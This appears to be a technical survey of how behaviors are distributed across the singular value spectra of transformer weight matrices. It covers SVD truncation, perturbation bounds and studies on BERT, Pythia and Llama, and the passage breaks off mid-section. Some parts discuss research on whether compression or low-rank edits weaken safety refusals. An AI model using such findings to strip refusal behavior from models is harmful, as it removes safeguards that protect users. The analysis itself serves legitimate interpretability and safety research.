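# Where behaviors sit in the singular value spectrum of language model weights

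## Singular values, truncation and the question

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. The strengths are called singular values, and the list of them from largest to smallest is the matrix's spectrum. A large language model consists mostly of matrices, so anyone who has its weights can compute a few hundred spectra and investigate what their different parts do.

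The question matters in practice because engineers often compress a model by keeping the components with large singular values and dropping the rest. The smaller model often does nearly as well on standard tests, but these mostly measure common abilities. They can miss behaviors that people want but rarely need, such as refusing to help with a crime or recalling a fact about an obscure town. If the components with small singular values carry those behaviors, compression removes them first and the average score barely changes. Whether they do is an empirical question, but an ambiguous one, because researchers have used "small" for positions in at least four different rankings.

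### The matrices in a transformer block

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks. Activations are the numbers computed along the way for a particular text, while weights are set during training and stay the same for every text.

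*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token's residual stream as the sum of its original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes its input from this sum through a linear projection and adds its result back through another. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

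Every block has an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention layer moves information between tokens. Its query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, produce vectors whose dot products set how strongly one token draws on another. The value matrix W_V computes the content that moves, and the output matrix W_O maps that content back into the residual stream. The MLP then works on each token separately. Garbers and Oh (2026), in *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, give the equations for a block of GPT-2, an older model with a simple layout:

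x̃ = x + Attn(LN₁(x))

x_next = x̃ + W_down φ(W_up LN₂(x̃))

Here LN is a rescaling step, W_up widens the vector, φ is a nonlinear function and W_down narrows the result. Newer models such as Qwen3 and Gemma3 have a third MLP matrix, W_gate, whose output multiplies that of W_up entry by entry. Each block in these models therefore has seven matrices, which Mingxue Xu (2026) analyzed for both families in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*. The query, key, value, gate and up matrices take their input from the residual stream, and W_O and W_down add their output to it. After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

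### Splitting a matrix and cutting off its tail

For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, the SVD is

W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

The vᵢ are the input directions and the uᵢ the output directions. Within each family the vectors have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another. Multiplying an activation vector x by W gives

Wx = Σᵢ σᵢ (vᵢ·x) uᵢ.

Component i takes the part of x that lies along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ, and adds that much of uᵢ to the output. The singular value is an amplification factor. It does not depend on how often real inputs point along vᵢ or on what later layers do with uᵢ, and these two omissions cause most of the difficulty in this subject.

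The sum of the squared entries of W, called its "energy", equals Σσᵢ². In pretrained models this energy spreads over a long tail. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) reports that, in the models it covers, the top 30 components explain only about 10–15% of the variance and the top 200 about 30–40%.

Truncation keeps the k components with the largest singular values and sets the rest to zero. An m-by-n matrix truncated this way can be stored as two factors, which takes k(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, this saves space only when k is below 2,048. Halving the storage means keeping 1,024 components and dropping the other three quarters.

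Carl Eckart and Gale Young proved in 1936 that, among all matrices of rank k or less, the truncated W has the smallest total squared difference from W, which equals the sum of the dropped σᵢ². This guarantee applies to the entries of W rather than to the layer's output. For a given input x, the squared output error is Σ σᵢ²(vᵢ·x)² over the dropped components. Its average over inputs equals the weight error only if inputs are equally strong in every direction and have the right overall scale, and real activations are far from meeting these conditions. *SAES-SVD* (2026) notes that plain truncation, which ignores activations, often reduces a compressed model's accuracy considerably. Zhu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Different Prompts, Different Ranks*, therefore treat the output error ‖W̃X − WX‖² as the objective that matters in use, where W̃ is the truncated matrix and the columns of X are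 the layer's inputs on some text. Practical SVD compression methods adjust W for such inputs before truncating it.

A small output error does not ensure a small change in behavior either. If a sentence about pouring milk could end in "cup" or "glass", raising both words' scores (logits) equally doesn't affect which one the model prefers, but a much smaller change in the difference between them can. Weilun Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested this at the unembedding, where no later layer can compensate for a change. Xu removed the directions with the smallest singular values, at 5, 10 and 20% of the rank, from ten open models. Compared with removing random subspaces of the same size, this changed the logits less in almost every model but increased the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the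 next token, more in every model.

This happens because a singular value of the unembedding reflects how much the whole vocabulary varies along a direction, counting every token equally. A prediction depends on a few plausible candidates, and those candidates differ disproportionately along the directions with the smallest singular values. This result concerns ordinary next-token prediction and a single matrix outside the blocks, so it does not show that rare behaviors are encoded in small components. If anything, it complicates that idea, since small components matter for general ability here too.

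### The hypothesis and how it could fail

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave an explicit early version of this idea in *MiLoRA*. Their method fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a narrower dataset) by adapting only the small components, on the grounds that these contain "noisy or long-tail information" while the large ones contain the important knowledge. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) considered a related conjecture that large singular directions might serve general purposes while small ones might be used to recite memorized text. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) applied similar reasoning to safety in *Decomposed Trust*. They argued that a truncated matrix can no longer produce any part of a refusal signal that lay in the discarded components, so the compressed model should refuse less reliably.

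For a behavior such as refusal, the hypothesis combines three claims:

1. A few directions in the weight matrices carry the behavior.
2. Those directions have small singular values.
3. Truncation therefore removes the behavior before it harms general ability.

Any of these can be false. A behavior that depends a little on each of a thousand components has no particular place in the spectrum, and truncation would weaken it gradually along with much else. A behavior that depends on a few directions with large singular values would survive most truncations. A behavior could also depend on a few directions with small singular values while general ability depends on others like them, and a truncation that removes both sets would damage both the behavior and general ability.

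General ability seems to depend on the large components. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* reports that masking singular vectors starting from the tail of the spectrum left performance virtually unchanged at first, while starting from the head damaged it immediately. Truncating the tail could therefore spare general ability, but this result does not show that any particular rare behavior is in the tail.

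*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) gives a strong reason not to infer that whatever a compressed model loses first sat in the small components. Wang and Bagci damaged eight instruction-tuned models in seven ways, none of which truncates a spectrum: random noise on the weights, zeroing of weights, removal of neurons, removal of layers, and three standard methods of pruning or quantization (storing weights with fewer bits). Short-answer abilities still failed in nearly the same order under the four random kinds of damage (median correlation 0.90), and facts with rare answers tended to be lost first under all seven. For capital cities, how often a country and its capital appeared together in a large text corpus predicted which capitals a damaged model still got right (median correlation 0.42).

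Rare facts were lost first even when a whole layer was removed, which takes out large and small components together, whereas noise arguably drowns out small components before large ones. So if a truncated model forgets rare facts, it may have stored them in small components, or the facts may have been fragile under any kind of damage. Telling these apart requires comparing truncation with equally severe damage that doesn't select components by singular value. The order of loss shared across types of damage was less stable for long answers such as code and multi-step reasoning, and it may not carry over to refusals.

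### A matrix with two components

All three claims are true by construction in an example with two singular values, σ₁ = 10 and σ₂ = 1. Out of every 10,000 inputs, 9,999 have size 1 and point along v₁, and the remaining one has size 8 and points along v₂. A common input then yields an output of size 10, and the rare input yields an output of size 8. The rare output is nearly as large as the common one, even though its singular value is a tenth as large, because the rare input is eight times as large.

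Dropping the second component removes 1 part in 101 of the matrix's squared weight, about 1%. Every common output stays exactly the same, but the rare output falls from 8 to zero. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other rank-one matrix is closer to W.

Ranking the components by the output they produce does not help. The mean squared output of the first component is 0.9999 × 10², or about 100, and that of the second is 0.0001 × 8², or 0.0064. The cut therefore removes only 0.0064% of the total, which makes the loss look about 150 times smaller than an estimate from the weights alone. The rare input would have to make up more than 61% of the data for the second component to rank first. Averaging over different data solves this, because on a dataset of only rare inputs the second component produces the entire output.

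Real inputs have some part along nearly every vᵢ, so no case in a trained model is this clean. But averages do hide local damage. Zhu and colleagues compressed LLaMA-7B with SVD and measured its perplexity (how badly it predicts text) separately on successive stretches of 2,048 tokens. Perplexity rose by a similar amount on most stretches but far more on a few, even though the original model had been stable on those. The team also estimated how much each component of one attention output matrix mattered for different kinds of text. The top components mattered for all of them. The importance of lower components depended heavily on the dataset, and math problems relied on a more dispersed set of components than encyclopedia text did. This fits the idea that some inputs need the tail, but the dispersal is evidence against the claim that only a few directions are involved.

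### Four spectra

Researchers have ranked directions by decomposing four objects, and the example's second component does not have the same position in all four rankings.

| Spectrum | What a high rank means | Place of the rare component in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, W | The matrix amplifies this direction strongly | Last |
| Outputs, WX | The layer produces much output along this direction on the chosen data | Last on the mixed data, first on rare inputs alone |
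| Weight change, ΔW | Further training changed the matrix strongly here | First, if further training added this component and nothing else |
| Loss curvature | Small changes to the weights here raise the average loss sharply | Probably last on the mixed data |

The output spectrum is the right choice when the data should define the behavior. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) collect a layer's inputs on a chosen dataset as the columns of X and compute the SVD of WX. If U holds the top k output directions, replacing W with UUᵀW gives the smallest output error on that dataset of any rank-k matrix. They do this once with refusals of harmful requests and once with ordinary instructions, and get two different rankings of output directions for the same weights.

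Let W = W₀ + ΔW, where W₀ is the matrix before further training and ΔW is the weight change. As the table shows, the component with the smallest singular value in W can have the largest in ΔW, so a finding about one spectrum does not transfer to the other. Keeping most of a matrix's energy (its squared weight) also does not guarantee that the model still works. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026), a study of learned algorithms, truncating each ΔW to rank 50 kept about 88% of its energy but left performance at chance. Performance began to recover only at ranks of about 80 to 100.

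*Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) distinguishes the order of directions from their share of energy. Truncating the ΔW of fine-tuned models preserved accuracy on the task and reduced the models' reliance on a spurious shortcut, a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't the reason for it. Yet ΔW was not close to low-rank. This suggests that inputs relevant to the task lie mostly along the top input directions of ΔW and inputs relevant to the shortcut mostly along the bottom ones, even though the bottom directions can hold substantial energy.

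Loss curvature measures how strongly a change to the weights affects prediction, rather than the size of anything in the matrix. Computing it exactly takes too much computation for a large model, so Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC. K-FAC uses two covariance matrices, A for the activations going into W and G for the gradients of the loss at its output. An eigenvector u of G and an eigenvector v of A form a component uvᵀ, and the product of their eigenvalues estimates the curvature along it.

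This is also an average over data. Each memorized passage has sharp curvature in its own direction, so the directions used for memorized text look flat when averaged across many passages. In the two-component example, the eigenvalue of A is about 1 along v₁ and 0.0064 along v₂. The rare component would come first only if its eigenvalue of G were more than about 150 times larger than the common component's.

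### Placing a given direction in the spectrum

Suppose an experiment has found a direction r in the residual stream whose presence goes with refusing a request. To place r in the spectrum of W_O or W_down, one might look for the uᵢ closest to it. That leaves out the strengths. For an input x, the amount of output along r is

r·Wx = Σᵢ σᵢ (r·uᵢ)(vᵢ·x) = (Wᵀr)·x.

The length of Wᵀr therefore measures how strongly inputs can drive the output along r. Because the vᵢ are perpendicular, its square splits into separate terms, ‖Wᵀr‖² = Σᵢ σᵢ²(r·uᵢ)², and component i supplies the share

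σᵢ²(r·uᵢ)² / ‖Wᵀr‖².

A direction can be very close to a small singular direction and still get about half its drive from a large one. For example, with the same singular values of 10 and 1, the direction r = (0.1, 0.995), written in terms of u₁ and u₂, is within six degrees of u₂, which has the smaller singular value. The first component contributes 100 × 0.01 = 1 to the drive, and the second contributes 1 × 0.99 = 0.99.

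Asante and colleagues' argument for the loss of refusal uses only the overlaps. They write the refusal vector as a sum of the uₖ with coefficients λₖ and show that the truncated matrix cannot produce the part along the dropped components, whose squared length is Σλₖ² summed over those components. This is correct, and for the r above that part is 99% of the squared length. Even so, the truncated matrix would still drive the output along r with about half the original squared strength. The derivation also does not show how large the sum is in a real model. A vector with no special relation to the spectrum of a square matrix would lose, on average, a fraction of its squared length equal to the fraction of components cut, so the hypothesis needs a measured loss well above that.

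The same reasoning applies to the five matrices that take their input from the residual stream. For an input direction q of length 1, component i's share is σᵢ²(q·vᵢ)² / ‖Wq‖². Both formulas treat inputs as equally strong along every vᵢ. With the example's lopsided inputs, the first component supplies over 99% of the average squared output along r, although the second supplies all of it on the one input in 10,000 that matters.

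## How a weight change moves singular values and directions

It makes sense to say that a behavior sits in component 3,000 of a matrix only if that component stays recognizable when the weights change slightly. If a little more training replaces u₃₀₀₀ and v₃₀₀₀ with quite different vectors, the number 3,000 doesn't identify anything in the model. Perturbation theory, the study of how small changes affect a matrix's decomposition, shows fairly clearly that large components are stable when their singular values are far from neighboring ones, while single components in the crowded part of the spectrum mostly aren't.

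### The spectrum of a random matrix

Training starts from random weights, so a random matrix is the natural baseline. Suppose its entries are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s. Let N be its larger dimension and c the smaller dimension divided by the larger. The Marchenko–Pastur law, from 1967, states that as the matrix grows, its singular values fill the range

s√N (1 − √c) to s√N (1 + √c)

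with a predictable density. In units of s√N, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, give that density as

f(x) = √(4c − (x² − 1 − c)²) / (πcx).

For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with s = 0.02, s√N is 1.28 and c is 1, so the singular values run from about 0 to 2.56. The average spacing between neighbors is 2.56/4,096, or about 0.0006. This range is called the bulk, and a singular value clearly outside it is called an outlier.

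A matrix that isn't square has a lower edge above zero. One attention head's query matrix might have 128 rows and 4,096 columns, so with the same s its singular values run from about 1.05 to 1.51. Each row is a random vector of length about 1.28, and 128 random vectors in a 4,096-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so no weighted combination of them comes close to canceling. In a square matrix with 4,096 rows, some combination nearly cancels, which produces a singular value near zero. Chance alone can therefore produce very small singular values in a square matrix, so they are not evidence that training did anything there.

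### Singular values can move only a little

Let E be a change to the weights and ‖E‖ its spectral norm, meaning its largest singular value. Weyl's inequality states that, for every i,

|σᵢ(W + E) − σᵢ(W)| ≤ ‖E‖.

For example, a random weight change E with norm 0.05 shifts a typical weight by about 0.0004, or 2% of the weights' standard deviation. It can't move any singular value by more than 0.05, wherever that value is in the spectrum.

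If E has rank r, there is a further limit: the new σᵢ must lie between the old σᵢ₊ᵣ and the old σᵢ₋ᵣ. A rank-one change of any strength therefore leaves each singular value except the largest between its two former neighbors. In the 4,096 example, this usually allows a shift of only about a thousandth. Adding a single component could transform what a model does without visibly changing a plot of the bulk.

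*Diffract* (Borodin, Krylova and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in real models. The team continued pretraining OLMo 2 models on math, instructions, code or ordinary text, and the singular values of the weight matrices hardly changed. When they put the old singular values back into the further-trained matrices and kept the new directions, the models performed as well as before. They conclude that the models adapted mainly through changes in their singular directions. If the weight change was small, Weyl's inequality would keep the singular values nearly constant, but no such inequality holds for the directions.

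### Directions turn when the gap is small

A two-by-two case shows why. Take a diagonal matrix with entries a and b, where a > b, and put a small number e in both off-diagonal positions. The singular directions turn by an angle θ with

tan 2θ = 2e / (a − b).

How far the singular directions turn depends on the size of the change, e, relative to the gap between the two singular values, a − b. They turn by 0.36 degrees if a − b is 8 and e is 0.05, and by about 32 degrees if both are 0.0006.

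The Davis–Kahan theorem makes this general for symmetric matrices. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give its usual form for a single eigenvector j:

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / min(|λ̂ⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ|, |λ̂ⱼ₊₁ − λⱼ|).

λ stands for an old eigenvalue and λ̂ for a new one, so the gap is the distance from the old eigenvalue to its new neighbors. This makes the bound hard to use when only the old matrix is known. Yu and colleagues prove a version that uses only the gaps between old eigenvalues but has an extra factor of 2 in the bound.

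Wedin extended the result to singular vectors in 1972. For the subspace spanned by the top r directions, his theorem gives

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (σᵣ − σᵣ₊₁ − ‖E‖),

provided that ‖E‖ is smaller than σᵣ − σᵣ₊₁. The relevant gap is the one at the cut, between the last singular value inside the group and the first one outside it. Gaps within the group don't matter, because directions can mix inside the group without changing the subspace. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a sharper numerator that counts only how strongly E acts on the directions in question. For a random E this is about half of ‖E‖.

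Suppose the largest singular value of a matrix is 20 and the next is 12. If the weights change by a matrix of norm 0.05, then sin θ ≤ 0.05/7.95, so the top direction turns by at most about 0.4 degrees. The version of the bound by Yu and colleagues, which uses only the singular values from before the change, gives a limit of about 0.9 degrees. Fine-tuning that changes the weights this little therefore can't noticeably turn a direction whose singular value is this far from the others.

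Bounding the movement of a single direction inside the spectrum requires a gap on both sides of its singular value, as *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) states. In the bulk of the 4,096 example, the typical gap is 0.0006, and the same change of norm 0.05 is about 80 times that size. The bound on the sine is therefore about 80, which rules out nothing because a sine cannot exceed 1. *Matrix Perturbation* (2023) notes that the gap is smaller than the norm of the change in many applications.

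### What happens to directions in the bulk

The classical theorem covers the worst case, in which the change is aimed at the directions being bounded, so an uninformative bound doesn't prove that those directions turn. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) gives a tighter bound for changes that are uncorrelated with the original matrix.

*The eigenvectors of Gaussian matrices with an external source* (Allez, Bun and Bouchaud, 2014) analyzes how a random change E affects the eigenvectors of a large N × N symmetric matrix with eigenvalues λᵢ. To first order, direction i gains a component along direction j of size Eᵢⱼ/(λᵢ − λⱼ). The effect therefore depends on how the spacing between eigenvalues compares with the individual entries of E, which are far smaller than its norm. If the entries are much smaller than the spacing, the directions stay where they were. If the two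 are comparable, each old direction spreads over a limited number of its nearest neighbors. When the norm of E is comparable to the width of the whole spectrum, each old direction spreads over all the new ones, with every squared overlap on the order of 1/N.

In the example, the entries of E are about 0.0004 and the spacing is about 0.0006, so the factor of 80 overstates the instability, but neighboring directions still mix substantially. For a change ten times as large, which alters a typical weight by 20% of the standard deviation, half of an old direction's squared length lies within about 120 positions on either side of its old place, according to the formula of Allez and colleagues. That formula is for symmetric matrices, so it is only a rough guide for singular vectors.

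The spreading is local, however. Those 120 positions correspond to a difference in singular value of less than 0.08. A claim about a broad band, such as the smallest tenth of the components, can therefore still hold after a change that makes any claim about one component meaningless. Directions near the edges of the band will mix with directions outside it, but most of those in the interior won't.

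The measurements by Borodin and colleagues fit the gap rule. After enough pretraining, the spectra of individual attention heads had several narrow peaks, where many singular values nearly coincide, and the directions at these peaks turned the most during continued pretraining. The team suspects that this structure helps models adapt quickly, but a simpler explanation could account for part of the pattern. When two singular values are equal, rotating their input directions and their output directions by the same angle leaves the matrix unchanged. A large rotation at a peak can therefore accompany a tiny change in the weights, so it isn't by itself evidence that the model learned something important there.

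### When a learned component becomes an outlier

Suppose training adds a component Auvᵀ, of strength A, to a random matrix, and u and v have no special relation to that matrix. The component then produces either a singular value above the bulk or no separate singular value, so we can't assume it appears in the new spectrum at position A.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché discovered this transition for covariance matrices, and Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi proved a version for singular values. In general, the threshold is c^(1/4) s√N. For a square matrix, this equals the root-mean-square singular value, s√N, so the added component stands out only if it is larger than that. In the 4,096 example, the threshold is 1.28. When A exceeds this, the new largest singular value is A + 1.28²/A, and the squared overlap between its direction and the added one is 1 − (1.28/A)².

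| Strength A of the addition | Largest singular value afterwards | Squared overlap of its direction with the added one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.56, the edge of the bulk | 0 |
| 1.28 | 2.56, the edge of the bulk | 0 |
| 1.50 | 2.59 | 0.27 |
| 2.56 | 3.20 | 0.75 |
| 5.00 | 5.33 | 0.93 |

An addition of strength 2.56 therefore produces a singular value of 3.2, because the random weights add to it, and the new top direction captures only three quarters of the added direction's squared length. An addition weaker than 1.28 produces no outlier. *On the principal components of sample covariance matrices* (Bloemendal, Knowles and colleagues, 2014) analyzes this case for covariance matrices. The addition spreads thinly over many bulk directions, with a slight bias toward those near the upper edge. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) applies the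 idea of a threshold to training. In its model, a direction aligned with the training signal separates from the random bulk only if the signal is strong enough relative to the variance of the initial weights.

A component can have a large effect even when it is too weak to see in the spectrum. For an input of length 1 along v, the random weights contribute about 0.02 to the output along u, and the addition contributes A. At A = 1, the addition can't be detected from the singular values, but its contribution is about 50 times that of the random weights.

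Whether a behavior looks like an outlier or part of the bulk can also depend on which matrix one decomposes, even when the weights are identical. Suppose the addition of strength 1 affects only one attention head. It leaves no outlier in the full 4,096-by-4,096 query matrix. In the head's 128-by-4,096 slice, however, an addition needs a strength of only 0.54 to produce an outlier, and the same component appears at about 1.67, above the bulk edge of 1.51. The slice's top output direction has a squared overlap of about 0.87 with u, but its top input direction has a squared overlap of only about 0.35 with v.

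The threshold also depends on the shape of the bulk. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that there is no threshold if all the singular values of a square matrix equal 1. In that case, an independent addition of strength 0.1 produces two outliers, at 1.05 and 0.95, and each of their directions has a squared overlap of about one half with the added direction. A weak addition can therefore end up partly at the top of the spectrum and partly at the bottom.

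### What truncation does to a weak component

This complicates the hypothesis. A weak learned behavior doesn't have to lie in any particular small singular direction, so no single cut is guaranteed to remove it.

In the random model, we can calculate how much of an addition's effect survives truncation, again measuring the effect as the output along u for an input along v. For a very weak addition, the average share that survives equals the share of the matrix's energy that survives. In the 4,096 example, this is 89% when the top half of the components is kept and 62% when the top quarter is kept. An addition of strength 1 keeps more of its effect, about 95% and 81% respectively, because it overlaps more with the upper part of the bulk. In both cases, the effect shrinks gradually as components are dropped, and the share of the effect lost is smaller than the share of components dropped.

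This calculation depends on the addition having no special relation to the existing directions. Training might violate that assumption, and the fine-tuning method MiLoRA does so on purpose by adapting only the small components. But even an addition aligned exactly with a small component raises that component's singular value by the addition's own strength. The smallest tenth of this spectrum has singular values below about 0.2, so the addition would have to be weaker than that for the component to stay there. Anyone who thinks refusal sits in the small components therefore has to explain why training would both place it there and keep it that weak. This is possible, since a weak component can still have a large effect if its inputs are large.

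### How close real attention weights are to random ones

Weyl's inequality and Wedin's theorem hold for every matrix, random or not. The warning about gaps also hardly depends on randomness, because thousands of singular values within a range a few units wide must mostly lie close together. The detection threshold and the truncation figures do depend on randomness. Attention matrices are a good place to check for it, because several researchers have recently measured how evenly the energy of these matrices spreads over the spectrum.

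Some of these matrices stay close to random. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) followed the query, key, value and output matrices of a 12-layer model over 30,000 training steps. At the start, 590 to 592 singular values held 99% of the energy, as the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts for a random 768-by-768 matrix. By the end, that number had fallen only to between 550 and 575 in every layer for all four matrices.

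In *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, Lee (2026) decomposed the query–key product W_QᵀW_K for every head of five models. Reaching 90% of the energy took 49 of 64 directions in GPT-2, 38 of 64 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and between 66 and 75 of 128 in three larger models. In Mistral-7B, the top 40 of 128 directions, fewer than a third, held 72% of the energy. Lee calls these spectra flat and argues that dropping any set of directions would remove a proportional share of capacity, which is too strong given this concentration.

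Lee gives no random baseline, but one can be calculated. For two independent random matrices of GPT-2's dimensions, the product would need about 50 of 64 directions, almost exactly what Lee found. With Mistral-7B's dimensions it would need about 108 of 128, against a measured 66. The spectra of GPT-2's heads are therefore about as flat as those of random matrices, while Mistral's are clearly more concentrated. The output spectrum was much more concentrated than the weight spectrum, with 2 to 11 components holding 90% of the variance in the attention scores that the models computed on real text.

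*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) compared the attention matrices of 11 models with the Marchenko–Pastur law. It estimated the noise level from the median squared singular value. With the usual formula for the edge, that method would flag about 31% of the singular values in a purely random square matrix as outliers. It flagged 37% in the query matrices of LLaMA-2-7B, so most of these could be ordinary bulk. The difference in energy is clearer, since the flagged values held 88% of the energy in those matrices, compared with the 72% that a random matrix would have above the same threshold.

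Two papers seem to disagree about how uneven the key weights of LLaMA-3-8B are. *Metis* (2025), a paper on training with low-precision numbers, describes them as strongly uneven, with a few singular values holding most of the energy. Dewage and colleagues found that, averaged over layers, 341 of the key matrix's 1,024 singular values held 75% of the energy. A random matrix of the same shape would have just over half its energy in that many, so the key weights are uneven, but 341 is far more than a few. The choice of layers may explain part of the disagreement, since *Metis* shows the key weights of the first and last layers. In eleven models built like GPT-2, Garbers and Oh found that spectra became narrower in the last few layers. Dewage and colleagues instead found that the outliers' share of energy falls from early to late layers, so it isn't settled which layers are closest to random.

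The model's performance also depends on components in the bulk of a trained matrix. When Dewage and colleagues removed all the flagged outliers from Mistral-7B's attention matrices, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, fell from 81% to 26%, about what guessing would give. In LLaMA-2-7B, they instead removed as many randomly chosen bulk components as there were outliers. HellaSwag accuracy fell only from 76% to 71%, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from 46% to 33%, where guessing gives 25%. The value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B were more sensitive. Removing about 219 bulk components per layer, roughly a quarter of those below the threshold, reduced MMLU accuracy from 66% to the level of guessing.

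Knowledge questions therefore seem to depend on the bulk more than sentence completion does, which partly supports the idea that small components matter for less common abilities. But the team drew the components at random from everything below the threshold. For a random square matrix, that threshold is above the median singular value, so the "bulk" includes many mid-sized components as well as the smallest ones. For LLaMA-3-8B's value matrices, the damage also extended to every broad subject area of MMLU, so it doesn't look like the selective loss of a rare behavior.

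## Removing one tenth of the spectrum at a time in BERT and Pythia

Dewage and colleagues did not remove the smallest components on their own, but Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) did in *Small Singular Values Matter*. They ranked each matrix's singular values, split them into ten equal groups, set one group at a time to zero and measured how much worse the model became.

The paper covers three models. BERT is an older model that reads text in both directions, and people usually fine-tune it for tasks such as classification. Pythia-410M is a small text generator whose developers saved many snapshots during pretraining. Llama-3.1-8B is a larger, more recent text generator. The paper changed between October 2024 and its publication at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Early drafts, including *Locating Information in Large Language Models via Random Matrix Theory* (2024), contain much stronger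 conclusions about alignment than the published abstract.

### Treating randomness as the absence of information

The singular values of a newly initialized matrix follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. Staats and colleagues therefore treat departures from that law after training as evidence of learning, and agreement with it as evidence of randomness. They apply this "zero information hypothesis" to singular vectors as well as singular values.

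In a large random matrix, the entries of a singular vector of length n look like draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n. The team runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each vector, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of its entries and the normal one. They compare this gap with those of simulated random vectors to get a p-value, then average the p-values over 15 neighboring vectors. For random vectors, the average should be near 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.075 (the draft gives 0.05).

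The test easily detects a vector concentrated on a few neurons, but it can miss a learned vector whose entries look normal. Checking for outliers among the singular values can also miss learning, because a weak addition to the matrix may not produce one.

Staats and colleagues also show, with small image classifiers, that a random-looking matrix can be important. They trained one network normally and another in a "lazy" regime, where the weights stay close to their random starting values. The normal network reached 53% accuracy and the lazy one 44%. Removing the smallest 20% of singular values hardly affected the normal network but clearly hurt the lazy one.

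They then froze the first two layers of a similar network at their random values and trained the rest. This network reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% when all layers were trained. When they removed 80% of the total singular value from those two layers, the partly frozen network's accuracy fell to chance, while the fully trained one still scored 50%. The later layers had apparently come to depend on fine details of the random layers' output. A component that agrees with the random law is therefore not necessarily safe to remove.

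### Comparing singular vectors with activations

To check whether the departures from randomness reflect anything in the data, the team collects the activations x that enter a layer and averages their products:

F = average of x xᵀ.

They call F the activation covariance matrix, although they don't subtract the mean. Its eigenvectors fⱼ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions along which the inputs are largest. For each input direction vₖ of the weight matrix, they compute

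Oₖ = maxⱼ (vₖ · fⱼ).

An overlap of 1 means that a component of the matrix responds to exactly one of these eigenvectors. Ignoring signs, chance would give an overlap of about 0.12 for BERT's 768-dimensional activations and about 0.06 for Llama's 4,096-dimensional ones. In the first MLP matrix of BERT's first block, vectors with singular values above or below the random range had large overlaps, while vectors with singular values inside it did not.

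However, the maximum is taken over all eigenvectors, whatever their eigenvalues, so a high overlap could be with a direction along which the inputs are very large or almost zero. *Small Singular Values Matter* concludes in its published abstract that small singular values capture "significant directions in the data", which holds only if the matching eigenvalues are fairly large. The removal experiments help test this, because a component with both a small singular value and tiny inputs would contribute almost nothing to the output.

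### Findings by type of matrix

| Matrix | Spectrum | Overlap with activation directions | Removing tenths in Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | Clear large outliers in BERT; also in Llama's query matrices | Substantial outside the random range in BERT | The largest tenth matters most, and the effect declines down the spectrum |
| Value | Close to random in BERT | Limited in BERT; present at the small end in an early Llama block | Similar decline |
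| Attention output | Few outliers | Little in BERT; none at the small end in the Llama blocks examined | Little effect beyond the largest values |
| MLP up | Outliers at both ends in BERT and Pythia | High at both ends in BERT | The smallest tenth matters more than the middle ones |
| MLP down | Small outliers in Pythia | Present at the small end in some Pythia blocks | The smallest tenth matters more than the middle ones |

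The shape of the matrices explains part of this pattern. BERT's and Pythia's MLP matrices are four times as long in one dimension as in the other, so the range of singular values expected from a random matrix starts at a third of its upper edge, and a trained singular value can fall noticeably below it. For a square matrix, that range starts near zero, so trained values have almost no room to fall below it.

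The attention output matrix is the most consistent case across models, but it isn't fully random. In block 20 of Llama, the singular vectors at both ends of its spectrum deviated significantly from the normal distribution. Unlike the smaller models, Llama also has overlap at the small end of the spectrum in most matrix types. In block 5, every type except attention output had this overlap, and in block 15 it was also weaker in the value matrix.

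In Pythia, the overlap at the small end appears late in pretraining, so training produced it and it is not left over from initialization. Even in the finished model, the down matrix of block 15 lacked this overlap and resembled an earlier stage of block 10. The overlap is better evidence that small components serve common inputs than rare ones, even though it appears late and a model might be assumed to learn common patterns first. F is an average over ordinary text, so a direction that matters only for one input in 10,000 would barely affect it.

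### Zeroing one tenth at a time

For the perplexity test, the team chose one matrix type in Pythia, such as the query matrices, and zeroed the same tenth of the spectrum in every block. They left the other matrix types intact and measured the increase in perplexity on BookCorpus, a collection of books. They repeated this for each tenth and each matrix type.

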